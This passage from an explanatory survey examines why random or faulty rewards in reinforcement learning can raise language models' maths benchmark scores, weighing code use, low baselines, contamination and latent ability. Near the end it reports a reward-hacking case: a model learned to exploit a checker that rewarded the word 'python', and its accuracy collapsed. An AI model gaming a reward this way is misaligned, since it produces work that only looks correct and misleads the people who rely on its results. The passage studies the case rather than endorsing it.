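Shao and colleagues first emphasized the model's habit of writing code. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python, and those answers were right more often than the others. False rewards raised the share containing Python to about 90% or more. Across the different rewards, 58.3% of the total gain came from questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code. Making it begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues put more weight on the limits on updates and say that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

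A simpler possibility is that the starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers' scores were lower, often because the prompts or answer formats didn't suit the original model. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen's apparent gain only returned the model to the score it got without the standard chat format.

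Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the explanation based on update limits. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved when they removed the limits, which affected at most 0.2% of the pieces of text anyway. Shao and colleagues had found no consistent gain without them. Chen and colleagues instead argue that stronger models lose less from random rewards. If n of 16 answers are correct, the expected loss compared with correct rewards is

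n × (16 − n) / 16

which is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This may explain why training is more stable for strong models, but a smaller loss is not a gain, and the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct. Their best evidence against contamination is that a Llama-based model improved as well. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its base model and the model that taught it both show contamination on MATH-500.

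Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide stronger evidence that leaked answers can't be the whole cause. They used newly generated word problems and saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its training. Two versions trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards:

| Version of OLMo-2 | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Average gain |
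|---|---|---|---|
| End of general pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Shortly after the switch to more task-focused text | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |

Because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. Another experiment replaced the training questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

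Memorized answers could not have helped the model with problems that didn't exist when it was trained. But most runs gained far less than the best ones, and the model may have learned templates it could reuse from similar problems in the task-focused text. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

These explanations can all be partly right. Qwen2.5 has clearly memorized much of MATH-500, it writes useful code, and it did badly with the original answer format. No one has measured how much each contributed to the 21.4 points. Doing so would require training a version of Qwen2.5 without the benchmark in its data.

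### Where the four categories still help

If a benchmark's problems were in the pretraining text, they are training examples, and a lower score on new problems of equal difficulty is a sign that the model overfit to the benchmark. The model has memorized an answer if it gives that answer only because it trained on the published solution. The memorized answer also works like a shortcut if the model recognizes the question instead of solving it, since recognition fails when the numbers change.

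The categories also help explain the effects of faulty rewards. Random mistakes act like label noise and mostly slow learning, but mistakes that follow a pattern can teach a shortcut. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

These four categories are less useful for explaining why coin-toss rewards can raise accuracy. A model that can solve a problem but writes the answer in the wrong format has not overfitted, memorized anything or learned a shortcut, and its labels may all be correct. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, two versions of OLMo both started at 3.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems, so their error rates did not distinguish them. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of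 the other 55%.
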